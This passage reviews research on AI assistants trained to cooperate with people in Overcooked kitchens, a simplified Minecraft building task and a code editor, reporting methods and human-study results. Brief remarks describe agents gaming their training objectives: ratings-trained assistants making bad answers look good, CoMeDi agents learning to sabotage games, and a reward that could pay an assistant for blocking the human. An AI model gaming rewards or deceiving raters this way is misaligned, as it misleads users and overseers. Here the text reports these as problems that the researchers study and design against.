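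114 people each played 20 one-minute games with assistants from every method and earned ten cents per soup. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play assistant delivered the most soup, significantly more than teams with a clone-trained, population-trained or self-play assistant. The clone-trained assistant again beat the self-play assistant, but tied with the population-trained one on deliveries. People preferred the clone-trained assistant to the population-trained one. They also preferred Fictitious Co-Play to the clone-trained assistant, though that preference was barely significant ($p = 0.047$).

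The incompetent partners were essential. When the researchers trained only with fully trained agents, deliveries with a cloned test player fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game, and deliveries with an untrained partner fell from 8.6 to 1.0. Quadrupling the number of agents to 128 barely helped. The incompetent partners likely mattered because the participants spent much of each game standing still. Expert self-play agents hardly ever do that, so an assistant trained only with experts gets almost no practice with a partner who stands still.

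The comparison may be somewhat unfair to human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and split them between a practice clone and a test clone, so each clone learned from only two or three games per kitchen, while Carroll's had learned from six to nine. The result shows that training with varied artificial partners can beat training with a clone of people, at least when the clone has learned from so few games.

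### A cook who wants tomatoes

Fictitious Co-Play trains every agent in its pool to maximize the game's score. Strouse and colleagues noted that their method might produce poor partners for people who have other aims. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a kitchen in which this happens.

In the Distant Tomato kitchen, customers accept soup made from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes take longer to fetch. Every agent in the pool therefore learned to cook only onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the assistant trained with that pool added onions to the pot, and the mixture was worthless. The person's goal is fully hidden because it can't be inferred from the rules of the game.

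Yu and colleagues gave some practice partners hidden preferences of their own. A partner's private reward is

$$R_w = \phi \cdot w,$$

where $\phi$ records events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and $w$ contains a randomly drawn weight for each kind of event. The partner trains to maximize $R_w$ alongside an agent that pursues the normal score. The researchers then discarded partners that behaved too much alike and kept a pool of 36, half with hidden preferences and half without. They proved that some private reward can produce any fixed way of playing. Armstrong and Mindermann used a similar fact to show why behavior doesn't reveal goals, but here it is useful, because random rewards can in principle generate any such player. People who adapt during the game fall outside the proof.

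With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the new assistant scored 278, compared with 16 for Fictitious Co-Play. The researchers also recruited 60 volunteers and assigned them to five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the assistants by helpfulness, then tried for a high score. They clearly preferred the new assistant. In Distant Tomato, it correctly added tomatoes to a half-filled tomato pot 1.4 times on average, while the three other assistants never did. With people who cooked onions, it did nearly as well as Fictitious Co-Play, scoring 340 to Fictitious Co-Play's 344.

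Letting people play freely first makes this a better test of helpfulness than rewarding them for soup, because people who want a high score may give up on tomatoes and follow the assistant. The method's weakness is that a designer has to write the list of events, and the pool will never include a partner whose preference involves none of them. Yu and colleagues also didn't compare their assistant with a clone-trained one, so the study doesn't show whether an assistant would have learned the same thing from recorded human play.

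### Partners chosen to be difficult

Random variation can waste effort on differences that don't matter, since two agents may take different routes to the same pot and still work together perfectly. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) therefore counts two ways of playing as different only if agents using them fail to work well together. Its method, CoMeDi, trains agents one after another and rewards each new agent for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with the earlier agent it is most compatible with.

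Taken literally, this rewards sabotage. An agent can put a plate in a strange place at the start, see whether its partner picks it up, and ruin the game if the partner doesn't. It then looks very different from the earlier agents, though its underlying strategy is much the same. To prevent this, CoMeDi starts some practice games with a random mixture of moves by the new agent's usual partner and by the earlier agent. It then switches without warning to normal cooperation and counts only the score from there on. Because the agent may now be able to score by cooperating in a strange-looking situation, sabotage lowers its score.

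Twenty-five people tried the resulting assistant in Coordination Ring. They averaged 3.68 with it, compared with 2.48 with a version that lacked the protection against sabotage and 2.08 with one trained by self-play. Games with an expert human partner averaged 3.25. By the researchers' classification, 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the strategy that ordinary self-play had found first. No one followed a single strategy throughout, which may be why the assistant's experience with other strategies helped.

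CoMeDi's criterion for a good partner can also exclude strategies that people use. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tested CoMeDi in Multi-Strategy Counter, a harder version of Counter Circuit with both onions and tomatoes. If one cook uses onions and the other uses tomatoes, they can spoil a pot beyond recovery. CoMeDi's protection against sabotage steers agents away from such situations, and CoMeDi agents never learned to use tomatoes.

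Liang and colleagues' own method, GAMMA, creates new partners by blending existing ones. A neural network compresses each recorded game into a short list of numbers, $z$, that captures a player's style. A second network predicts that player's next move from $z$ and the game so far. Drawing a new $z$ produces a partner that was not in the recordings, and the assistant plays with a new partner in every practice game. The recordings can come from people, artificial agents or both.

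Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, replaced the random draws with a search for partners that the assistant handles badly. Their method, GOAT, looks for the $z$ that maximizes

$$\text{regret} = V(\pi_P, \pi_P) - V(\pi_P, \pi_C),$$

the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the assistant. The subtraction matters. A search for the partner with whom the assistant scores worst tends to find one that stands in a corner, but that partner also scores nothing with its own copy, so its regret is zero. And because the search can change only $z$ and not the networks, it can't teach a partner to sabotage.

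Forty people played with GOAT and five other assistants. In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% higher than GAMMA, the best previous method. In Counter Circuit, their scores did not differ significantly, possibly because both were close to the best achievable score.

### Kitchens the assistant has not seen

All these assistants trained in the kitchen where people later tested them. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchen as well as the partner. They trained a group of self-play agents across randomly generated kitchens, kept early, middle and late versions of each agent, and trained the assistant with these versions in similarly varied kitchens. The assistant also had to predict the kitchen's state one step later, which it couldn't do well without anticipating its partner.

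Seventy-three people each played in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, with this assistant and five others. Most of the other assistants had trained specifically for these kitchens, while this one had never trained in either. It still scored highest in both, and people rated it more adaptive and less frustrating than the others.

The assistant also seems to estimate how good its partner is. Suppose one pot needs a single onion and a nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the assistant tends to use the nearer pot and leave the last onion to the partner. With a poorly trained one, it walks to the other pot and makes sure at least one soup gets started. The researchers trained a classifier to recover the partner's level of training from the assistant's internal activity, then applied it to games with people. The people it classed as highly trained reported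 the most experience with *Overcooked*, though the match was loose. The assistant learned to infer skill, a modest kind of intent modeling, entirely from artificial players.

### How much coordination the game requires

Artificial variety may have succeeded because of what playing in these kitchens requires. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, argue that agents fail together in the original game mostly because they reach unfamiliar situations, and only rarely because their strategies conflict. They trained ten agents by self-play and scored each when paired with itself and with the other nine. Then they trained ten agents by self-play again, but started the practice games from situations that had come up when those agents played with one another. The agents never practiced with one another, so they could not develop shared habits.

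| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with itself | Ordinary self-play, with another agent | Varied starting situations, with another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Two kitchens had no problem to solve, and in the other three the new starting situations removed most of it. This supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. However, the experiment makes things easy for the agents, because the starting situations came from the same agents that later served as test partners. An unfamiliar partner might produce situations that none of them had encountered, and Gessler and colleagues didn't test the agents with people.

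Their other objection is that both players in the original game can see everything, so neither has to find out what the other knows. In OvercookedV2, players see only their surroundings, and in the new kitchens only one can see which soup the customer ordered. The other has to learn it from signals or from what the first player does. Every method they tried did badly with unfamiliar partners. In one of the simpler kitchens, self-play agents scored 154 when paired with themselves and −55 when paired with each other, because serving the wrong soup loses points. Fictitious Co-Play did better but scored only 46, and it scored 6 in a kitchen where the players must invent a signaling code during the game. The researchers used a fairly small pool of partners and think a larger one might help.

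A user with a hidden goal is much like the player who can see the order. Apart from the tomato experiments, the original kitchens mostly test whether an assistant copes with surprising behavior, which is much easier than working out what a person wants.

### What holds with people, and whether clones predict it

Self-play on its own did worse with people than the best alternative in all three human studies that included it. Whether an assistant also needs human data is less settled. Strouse and colleagues found that training with varied artificial partners worked better than training with a clone of human play. Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 people and nine assistants, using a few dozen recorded human games. In Multi-Strategy Counter, their clone-trained assistant beat Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and a third method based on a varied pool. Both results may be right, because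 Strouse's clones were trained on less data and a kitchen with two recipes leaves more room for human habits that artificial agents don't discover.

For the best assistant in their study, Liang and colleagues trained the partner generator on artificial players, adjusted it with the human games, and drew new partners from around the average human style. This assistant beat the strongest of the older methods by 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in Multi-Strategy Counter. GOAT, which used no human data, later did better than a clone-trained assistant in the harder kitchen, but the only version of GAMMA that Chaudhary and colleagues compared it with also used none. The evidence so far therefore favors artificial variety plus a little human play over a clone alone. It is still unclear whether a better search for partners could make the human play unnecessary.

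Testing with people is expensive, so most of these studies first ranked their assistants by pairing them with a cloned player. These tests usually identified the assistant that did best with people, but they were less reliable at predicting where it would win and by how much.

| Study | With a cloned test player | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Clone-trained assistant far ahead of self-play | Ahead overall, by less |
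| Strouse and colleagues | Fictitious Co-Play first, self-play behind the clone-trained assistant | Same order |
| Yu and colleagues | Hidden preferences ahead in Asymmetric Advantages, level with the best rival in Counter Circuit | Level in Asymmetric Advantages, ahead in Counter Circuit |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | GOAT ahead of GAMMA in both kitchens | Level in Counter Circuit, ahead in Multi-Strategy Counter |
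| Zhang and colleagues | Varied partners and kitchens first | Same winner |

In Yu and colleagues' study, results with the clone differed from results with people in both of these kitchens. The researchers found that the clones' games covered only a narrow part of the range of people's games, so preparing an assistant for unusual players does little to raise its score with clones. Clones of players who cooked onions also couldn't have revealed the tomato failure, so the team wrote scripted partners by hand.

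Scores with clones are also hard to compare across studies. When Yu and colleagues retrained Fictitious Co-Play, it scored 283 with the clone from one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, while the best published result was 141. Their own method scored 300, so careful training made far more difference than the choice between the two methods.

Clones are least trustworthy for judging an assistant that trained with one, and Liang and colleagues left such assistants out of their simulated comparison. In Strouse and colleagues' test, the clone-trained assistant had the advantage of having practiced with a similar clone but still scored lower than Fictitious Co-Play, which makes that result more convincing.

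## A Minecraft assistant that infers what the player is building

In most of the Overcooked kitchens, the assistant had a known goal, making soup, and only had to adapt to its partner's habits. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that has to infer the goal. It helps someone build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break cubic blocks, but it is never given the house plan.

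### A reward that only one player knows

The researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a human and an assistant receive the same reward but only the human knows the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the reward at each step as $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and $\theta$ is the goal. Both players know the prior probability of each goal, and each sees the other's actions. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to reveal the goal and the assistant has a reason to learn it.

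An assistant trained on people's ratings can score well by making a bad answer look good. In an assistance game, creating a false impression brings no reward, because the reward depends on progress toward the goal, not on anyone's opinion. This is possible in training because the training program picks the goal and can check the progress.

The training program also needs a human model, $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, which gives the probability of each human action for a given state and goal. Developers fix this model and search for the assistant policy that earns the most reward when paired with it. Inferring goals from behavior requires an assumption about how the two are related. The human model supplies that assumption, so its errors carry over to the assistant.

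Laidlaw and colleagues use a world of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. The hidden goal is a complete plan, taken from a collection of houses people had built in Minecraft and scaled down where necessary. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

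If $d(s,\theta)$ is the number of blocks that the players still have to place or break to finish the house, the reward for a step that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta).$$

A correct placement or removal earns one point and an incorrect one loses a point. Some useful work, such as digging the foundation, requires little knowledge of the plan, but decorating the house requires a lot.

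### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built almost nothing

The researchers first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It practiced with a model that was trained to imitate real players and could see the plan. Alone, this model completed 71% of the house with 200 placements and removals. With the PPO assistant, it completed 72% with 203, and the assistant contributed nothing.

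If the assistant is right about a block with probability $p$, the expected reward for placing it is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is positive only if $p$ is above one half. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, so early training mainly teaches it to stop building. Once it stops, it gets no more feedback on which of its guesses would have been right.

The reward is also noisy, because it includes points for the human's actions, which the assistant controls only indirectly, and because a sensible guess about the plan sometimes loses a point. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO fails because it has to learn both what the goal is and how to act on it from this one signal.

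They raised the assistant's share of the house to 7% by rewarding it only for its own blocks, giving it extra training in choosing the right block type, and removing the network's memory of earlier steps. They point out that the first change could let the assistant earn more reward by stopping the human from building. Without that change, PPO assistants wandered about or kept placing and breaking the same block. Removing a wrong block earns back the point lost by placing it.

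### Predicting the plan, then searching

The researchers' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the next state and reward for each move. The Minecraft assistant has access to neither, because the next state depends on the human's action and the reward depends on the hidden plan.

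AssistanceZero's network therefore predicts both. From the history of the game so far, it estimates which block type belongs in each cell and what the human will do next. It also suggests promising actions for the assistant and estimates the total reward still to come. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an assistant action to try, favoring those that the network suggests and those that have gone well earlier in the search.
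2. Draw a human action from the network's prediction.
3. Work out the resulting state, and estimate the reward by averaging over the possible plans.
4. Continue from there until the search reaches a situation it has not yet examined. Use the network's estimate of future reward for that situation, and update the value of every action that led to it.

The average in the third step is

$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h'),$$

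where $h$ is the history and $h'$ is the same history with the two new actions added. What the human does in the imagined future therefore changes the assistant's estimate of the plan. The program never has to list $10^{400}$ houses, because each placement or removal affects only one cell. If the network gives a cell a 70% chance of being stone and a 30% chance of being empty, placing stone there is worth 0.4 points on average.

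During training, the search runs 100 times before each action, and the assistant favors the action the search tried most often. After a batch of play, the training program adjusts the network to give higher probability to the true plan, the human's real actions and the search's choices. The network therefore learns about every cell of the house, including those where the assistant placed nothing, and can keep learning about the plan even while its predictions are too uncertain for the assistant to build.

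The AssistanceZero assistant built about 27% of the house when paired with the same clone. The clone needed 158 placements and removals, down from 200 when it built alone, and the pair completed 80% of the house. The assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off its search after training, so its advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation during play. Without a memory of earlier steps, it contributed nothing, presumably because the evidence about the plan is spread over many past actions.

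This was a matched test, so it could not show whether the clone was a good substitute for a person.

### Planners, clones and a mixture of the two

Earlier work on inferring goals often used planners as models of people. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modeled a person as someone who plans a limited way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Because this model allows for mistakes and backtracking, their program could infer goals accurately even from failed attempts. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) combined a planner with what the person said. The method's guesses about which gem a player wanted were closer to people's guesses than those of the other methods compared.

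Laidlaw and colleagues object that planners can still act quite differently from real people. Planning for every possible goal is also much easier when the goals are a few gems than when they are $10^{400}$ houses.

The researchers compared eight human models of three kinds. Two were reward-driven players trained to build houses alone, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO player's training included a bonus for randomness, so it is roughly a noisily rational player. Three were clones, trained on 18 recorded games by five people. In half of the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. One clone learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from both.

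The other three used piKL, a method that Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed because clones of strong players play worse than the players they copy. One clone of chess players rated 1900 to 1999 was hundreds of rating points weaker than they were. piKL begins with a clone and improves its moves by searching ahead, but penalizes moves that the clone considers unlikely. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, write the probability of choosing action $a$ as

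$$P(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the clone's probability for the action, $Q(a)$ is the reward that the search expects from it, and $\lambda$ sets how closely to follow the clone. If the clone considered all actions equally likely, this would be the usual formula for noisy rationality, with $\beta = 1/\lambda$.

Suppose the clone gives a 60% chance to walking on and a 40% chance to placing a needed block, and placing it is worth one point more. With $\lambda = 1$, the chance of placing the block rises to 64%. With $\lambda = 0.25$, it rises to 97%, so the clone's probabilities have little effect on the choice.

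In chess and Go, a moderate amount of search improved both playing strength and the prediction of human moves. For chess players rated 1900 to 1999, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. The benefit was smaller for weaker players, which fits the idea that strong players plan further ahead.

For Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues built the piKL player, a tree search guided by a clone, and adjusted how far the search could depart from the clone. At the closest setting they report, the player predicted people best but built too slowly, and at the loosest it built faster than people. They chose a setting in between that roughly matched people's speed.

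### The best predictor did not train the best assistant

The researchers measured prediction with cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what the person did, so lower is better. They also had each model build 1,000 houses alone. They then trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each model and tested each of the eight assistants with each of the eight models for 100 games. The last column of the table gives the median number of placements and removals that the test players still had to make. Without an assistant, the median was 241.

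| Human model used in training | Cross-entropy on people's assisted games | House built alone in 10 minutes | Median actions by test players |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.24 | 99% | 227 |
| AlphaZero | 6.52 | 100% | 212 |
| Clone, solo games | 2.15 | 30% | 204 |
| Clone, assisted games | 2.06 | 40% | 190 |
| Clone, all games | 1.99 | 41% | 201 |
| piKL, solo games | 2.37 | 66% | 181 |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.29 | 74% | 176 |
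| piKL, all games | 2.20 | 75% | 182 |

People built 80% of the house in 10 minutes. The reward-driven players built much faster and were very poor at predicting what people did. With natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.99 means the best clone typically assigned the person's next action a probability of about 14%, out of thousands of conceivable actions. The PPO player typically assigned it less than one chance in 100,000. The two reward-driven players also produced the least helpful assistants.

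Among the other six models, all three clones predicted people in assisted games better than any piKL player did, but all three piKL players produced better assistants. The clones build at about half the speed of people, probably because small errors accumulate until the clones get stuck. An assistant trained with a clone therefore encounters fewer nearly finished houses and less of how a competent builder behaves. Cross-entropy doesn't capture this because it measures predictions one action at a time, in situations that real people reached.

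However, three of the eight test players were themselves piKL players, which could favor assistants trained with piKL. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for each pairing of test player and assistant, so this can be checked. Clones needed an average of 163 actions with the clone-trained assistants and 165 with the piKL-trained ones. The averages were 202 and 182 for piKL players, and 458 and 385 for the two reward-driven players.

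The advantage of training with piKL also appears with the reward-driven players, which none of these six assistants had practiced with, so it isn't purely the benefit of a familiar partner. It disappears only when the test player is a clone. Training with piKL is the better choice if real builders resemble piKL players, as their speed suggests, but the choice makes little difference if they resemble clones.

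A poorly matched assistant can be worse than none. The PPO player needed 389 actions to build a house alone and 529 with the assistant trained on the clone of all games.

Results with people in another game also favor piKL. Hu and colleagues trained an agent for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and give each other hints about them. The agent practiced with piKL players of varying skill and did better with expert human partners than an agent trained with a plain clone. But the researchers also kept the agent's own play close to human habits and let it search ahead during games, so the better human model may account for only part of the improvement.

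### Sixteen people and four ways of building

For their remaining tests, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with the piKL model of all games. They compared it with an assistant trained roughly the way developers train coding and chat assistants. For this second assistant, they generated 10,000 games with the clone of all games, removed the plans, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action, much as a code completion model learns from other people's programs. They then fine-tuned the network to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games.

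With a piKL player, this fine-tuned assistant built 3% of the house and saved the player about four actions out of 245. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26% and saved about 65 actions, though it had the advantage of training with the same piKL player.

The researchers then recruited 16 people and gave each a house to build that none of the assistants had seen. Each participant built the house once for practice, then once each alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human helper. The order of the last four builds varied to balance the effect of familiarity with the house. Participants did not know what kind of assistant they had.

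They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human helper. They also needed to place and remove significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone, although the researchers used a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach. So an assistant trained only with a stand-in was useful to people, but clearly less useful than a human helper who couldn't see the plan either.

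The comparison with the fine-tuned assistant provides less evidence about human models, because the two assistants differed both in how they learned and in whose behavior they learned from. The fine-tuned one also had only nine games of expert help to imitate. Nobody played with an AssistanceZero assistant trained on a plain clone, so the ranking of human models is based only on simulated players.

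The participants also had unusually clear goals. A transparent blueprint in the game showed them exactly what to build, so the assistant never had to help someone who was still deciding what they wanted.

### What the assistant learned from a correction

Participants were particularly impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant responded when they undid its work. Laidlaw and colleagues show one game in which it had built the stone walls one block too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the correct height of the whole wall from that single removal and helped break the rest. In other games, it dug out a foundation after the player had marked the outline, and continued a roof that the player had started.

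These responses, which nobody programmed, probably arose because the network had learned from its training houses that the top of a wall is usually level. When a player breaks one block, that shows its cell should be empty, which makes it more likely that neighboring cells at the same height should be empty too. The search then assigns a higher value to breaking those blocks than to leaving them.

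Laidlaw and colleagues did not test whether this depends on the human model. It plausibly does, because the assistant has to learn how much to infer from a broken block. A reward-driven player rarely breaks a block by accident, so an assistant trained with one might treat a single removal as near-certain evidence. A clone makes more mistakes, so an assistant trained with it might wait for a second removal.

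People may also correct an assistant to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that a person's best action in an assistance game generally depends on what the assistant currently believes. Someone who sees that the assistant has the wall height wrong might break the most visible block first. The piKL player doesn't plan this way, because its search assumes that the other player will do nothing. Any teaching in its behavior has to come from the recorded games used to train its clone, and only half of those included a helper.

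Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using the same approach for chat, with one language model instructed to play a person with a given task and another to judge whether the task was completed. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) sets up an assistance game of this kind, with goals written in ordinary language. The assistant's internal model of the user differs from the simulator it talks to, so the test doesn't fully match the assistant's assumptions about the user.

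## A coding assistant trained on another model's programs

The Minecraft assistant estimates what the finished house will look like and builds to match. An assistant can also help without committing to a goal, by doing the parts of the work that involve no real choice and leaving the rest to the user. Ellis and colleagues trained their coding assistant to do this using programs written by Gemma, and used a second model to determine which parts of those programs the assistant would learn to write.

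### Empowerment instead of a goal

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry about what happens next. A person with one light switch can bring about two outcomes, which is one bit. Three separate switches allow eight outcomes, or three bits. If the wires are cut, the person's empowerment is zero.

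An assistant can try to increase a person's empowerment without knowing which outcome the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes training assistants this way, by maximizing the influence of the person's actions on their environment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, 2025) uses empowerment to evaluate agents, because it is a goal-independent measure that complements their success rate.

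Unlike an assistance game, this approach requires no set of goals and no reward, but it also treats all outcomes as equally valuable. An assistant that keeps other possibilities open doesn't help someone who has already decided what a function should do and only wants it finished. Giving one person more control can also leave others who share the same space with less, though this matters little in a code editor with one user.

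For coding, Ellis and colleagues define the user's empowerment as

$$I(\ell^{H}_{n+1};\,\ell^{+}\mid \ell_{1:n}),$$

where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program so far, $\ell^{H}_{n+1}$ is the next token (a word or piece of a word) that the user types, and $\ell^{+}$ is a later state of the program. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. It can't exceed the entropy of the next token, $H$, which measures how unpredictable that token is:

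$$I(\ell^{H}_{n+1};\ell^{+}\mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(\ell^{H}_{n+1}\mid \ell_{1:n}) - H(\ell^{H}_{n+1}\mid \ell^{+},\ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell^{H}_{n+1}\mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

Suppose a programmer has begun a loop, and the next token has a 98% chance of being the usual one and a 2% chance of being one alternative. The entropy is then about 0.14 bits, so typing that token gives the programmer very little control over the result. An even choice between storing the data in a list or a dictionary gives the programmer up to one bit of control. The assistant should therefore write the loop and leave the choice of data structure to the programmer.

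However, the formula doesn't distinguish important choices from trivial ones. If the user only adds text, the later program always contains the token, so the subtracted term is zero and empowerment equals entropy. An unusual variable name then counts as much as an unusual algorithm. A long constant copied from the problem statement is hard to predict, but copying it involves no decision. A comparison sign may be easy to predict even when it determines whether the program is correct.

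### Where a suggestion stops

Calculating the entropy exactly would require the user's true probabilities. Ellis and colleagues instead use a language model's probabilities, $\hat\pi$, to measure how surprising the token in the training program is, $-\log_2\hat\pi$. This language model is the assistant model before fine-tuning, and it is given the program so far but not the problem statement.

Their method, Empower, cuts each training program at a random point and keeps the longest continuation whose total surprise stays below a limit $\eta$:

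$$i^{*}=\arg\max_i\{\,i : -\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid\ell_{1:n})<\eta\,\}.$$

This is the same as requiring the product of the token probabilities to stay above $2^{-\eta}$. The assistant then learns to write that passage and no more. Here is an invented example with four tokens:

| Token | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.931 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.838 |
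| 4 | 0.60 | 0.503 |

With $\eta = 0.32$, the product has to stay above 0.80, so the passage ends after the third token. With $\eta = 4$, the product only has to stay above 0.0625, so the passage includes the fourth token and continues. If every later token also had a probability of 0.60, the passage would be eight tokens long.

The limit applies to the whole passage, so the passage doesn't always end at a decision. When $\eta = 0.32$, a run of tokens with probability 0.98 ends after ten tokens because small amounts of surprise add up. When $\eta = 4$, a passage can contain three even two-way choices, and the chance of guessing all three correctly is one in eight. Ellis and colleagues describe an assistant that "completes the obvious and no more", which fits the lower setting much better.

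The surprise of the tokens also depends on who wrote the program. If a writer's true probabilities are $\pi_H$, the average surprise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_H}[-\log_2\hat\pi] = H(\pi_H) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_H\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

The first term is the entropy that the method is meant to estimate. The second is an error that grows as the writer's habits diverge from the scorer's predictions. Suppose a programmer always names a loop counter "idx", and the scorer gives that name a probability of 10%. The entropy is zero because the name never varies, but the estimate is 3.3 bits. With $\eta = 0.32$, the passage would end there, and the assistant would learn to leave the name to the user even though there was nothing to decide.

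### Tests with a model as the programmer

In the main simulated test, Gemma played the programmer on 554 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated benchmark. In each round, the assistant suggested code, and Gemma accepted or rejected it, then added up to ten tokens of its own. Gemma could see the problem, but the assistant could see only the program. Each run lasted up to 50 rounds.

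Ellis and colleagues fine-tuned three models with Empower, using $\eta = 0.32$. They compared each with the same model without fine-tuning, and with a copy trained to produce the next 10 or 20 tokens of the training programs, whether or not those tokens were predictable. They then repeated the test with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, as the programmer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

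| Programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Clone, 20 tokens | Untrained | Untrained, 10-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Gemma | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 16.1 | 17.4 |

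The standard errors are between one and two percentage points, so Empower has a clear lead in most rows, but not over the untrained Qwen3-8B with a 10-token limit when Llama was the programmer. The clones learned from programs by the same model they later assisted, but they did about as well as untrained assistants when Gemma was the programmer and worse when Llama was. Training on the stand-in's programs evidently helped only when it was limited to the predictable parts.

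Empower also led in all six comparisons on a score that accounts for the programmer's effort. A correct program scores $0.999^{\,0.1R+0.5W}$, where $R$ is the number of suggested tokens the programmer read and $W$ is the number of tokens the programmer wrote. If the programmer reads 400 tokens and writes 200, a correct program scores 0.87. The weights reflect an assumption that writing code is usually harder than checking it.

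According to the 2025 abstract, Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. In the full results, the average gain over the 20-token clones is smaller, at about 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. Only one of the six comparisons comes close to 192%.

The repeat with Llama was less independent than it appears, because Llama also wrote a new set of training programs for it. In both simulated tests, the same model wrote the assistant's training programs and played the programmer. Ellis and colleagues didn't test an assistant trained on Gemma's programs with Llama as the programmer, which would have shown whether the assistant depends on one model's habits. Swapping the user model in this way exposed the weakness of the bigram policy for booking flights.

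The simulated programmers also could not edit what they had already written. Their instructions were to accept any suggestion, however short, that helped and introduced no bug. A real programmer can delete accepted code, ignore a suggestion by continuing to type, or find a correct suggestion distracting.

### Eighteen people try the assistant

For a test with people, Ellis and colleagues built an editor resembling GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant that suggests code as the user types. Each of the 18 participants worked on one of two Python problems, one about a player walking across a grid with lava squares and the other about a keyboard with keys that change how later letters appear. Participants spent 25 minutes on the problem without help, then 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

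One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower at $\eta = 4$. The other was the same model without Empower training, with suggestions limited to 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues chose this pair because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer them. The Empower assistant here had a much looser limit than the one in the simulated tests, and the paper doesn't explain why pilot participants preferred it.

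Fourteen of the 18 participants, or 78%, said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. The reported p-value of 0.015 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.031. Seventeen of the 18 said they had to delete the Empower assistant's work less often.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
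| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

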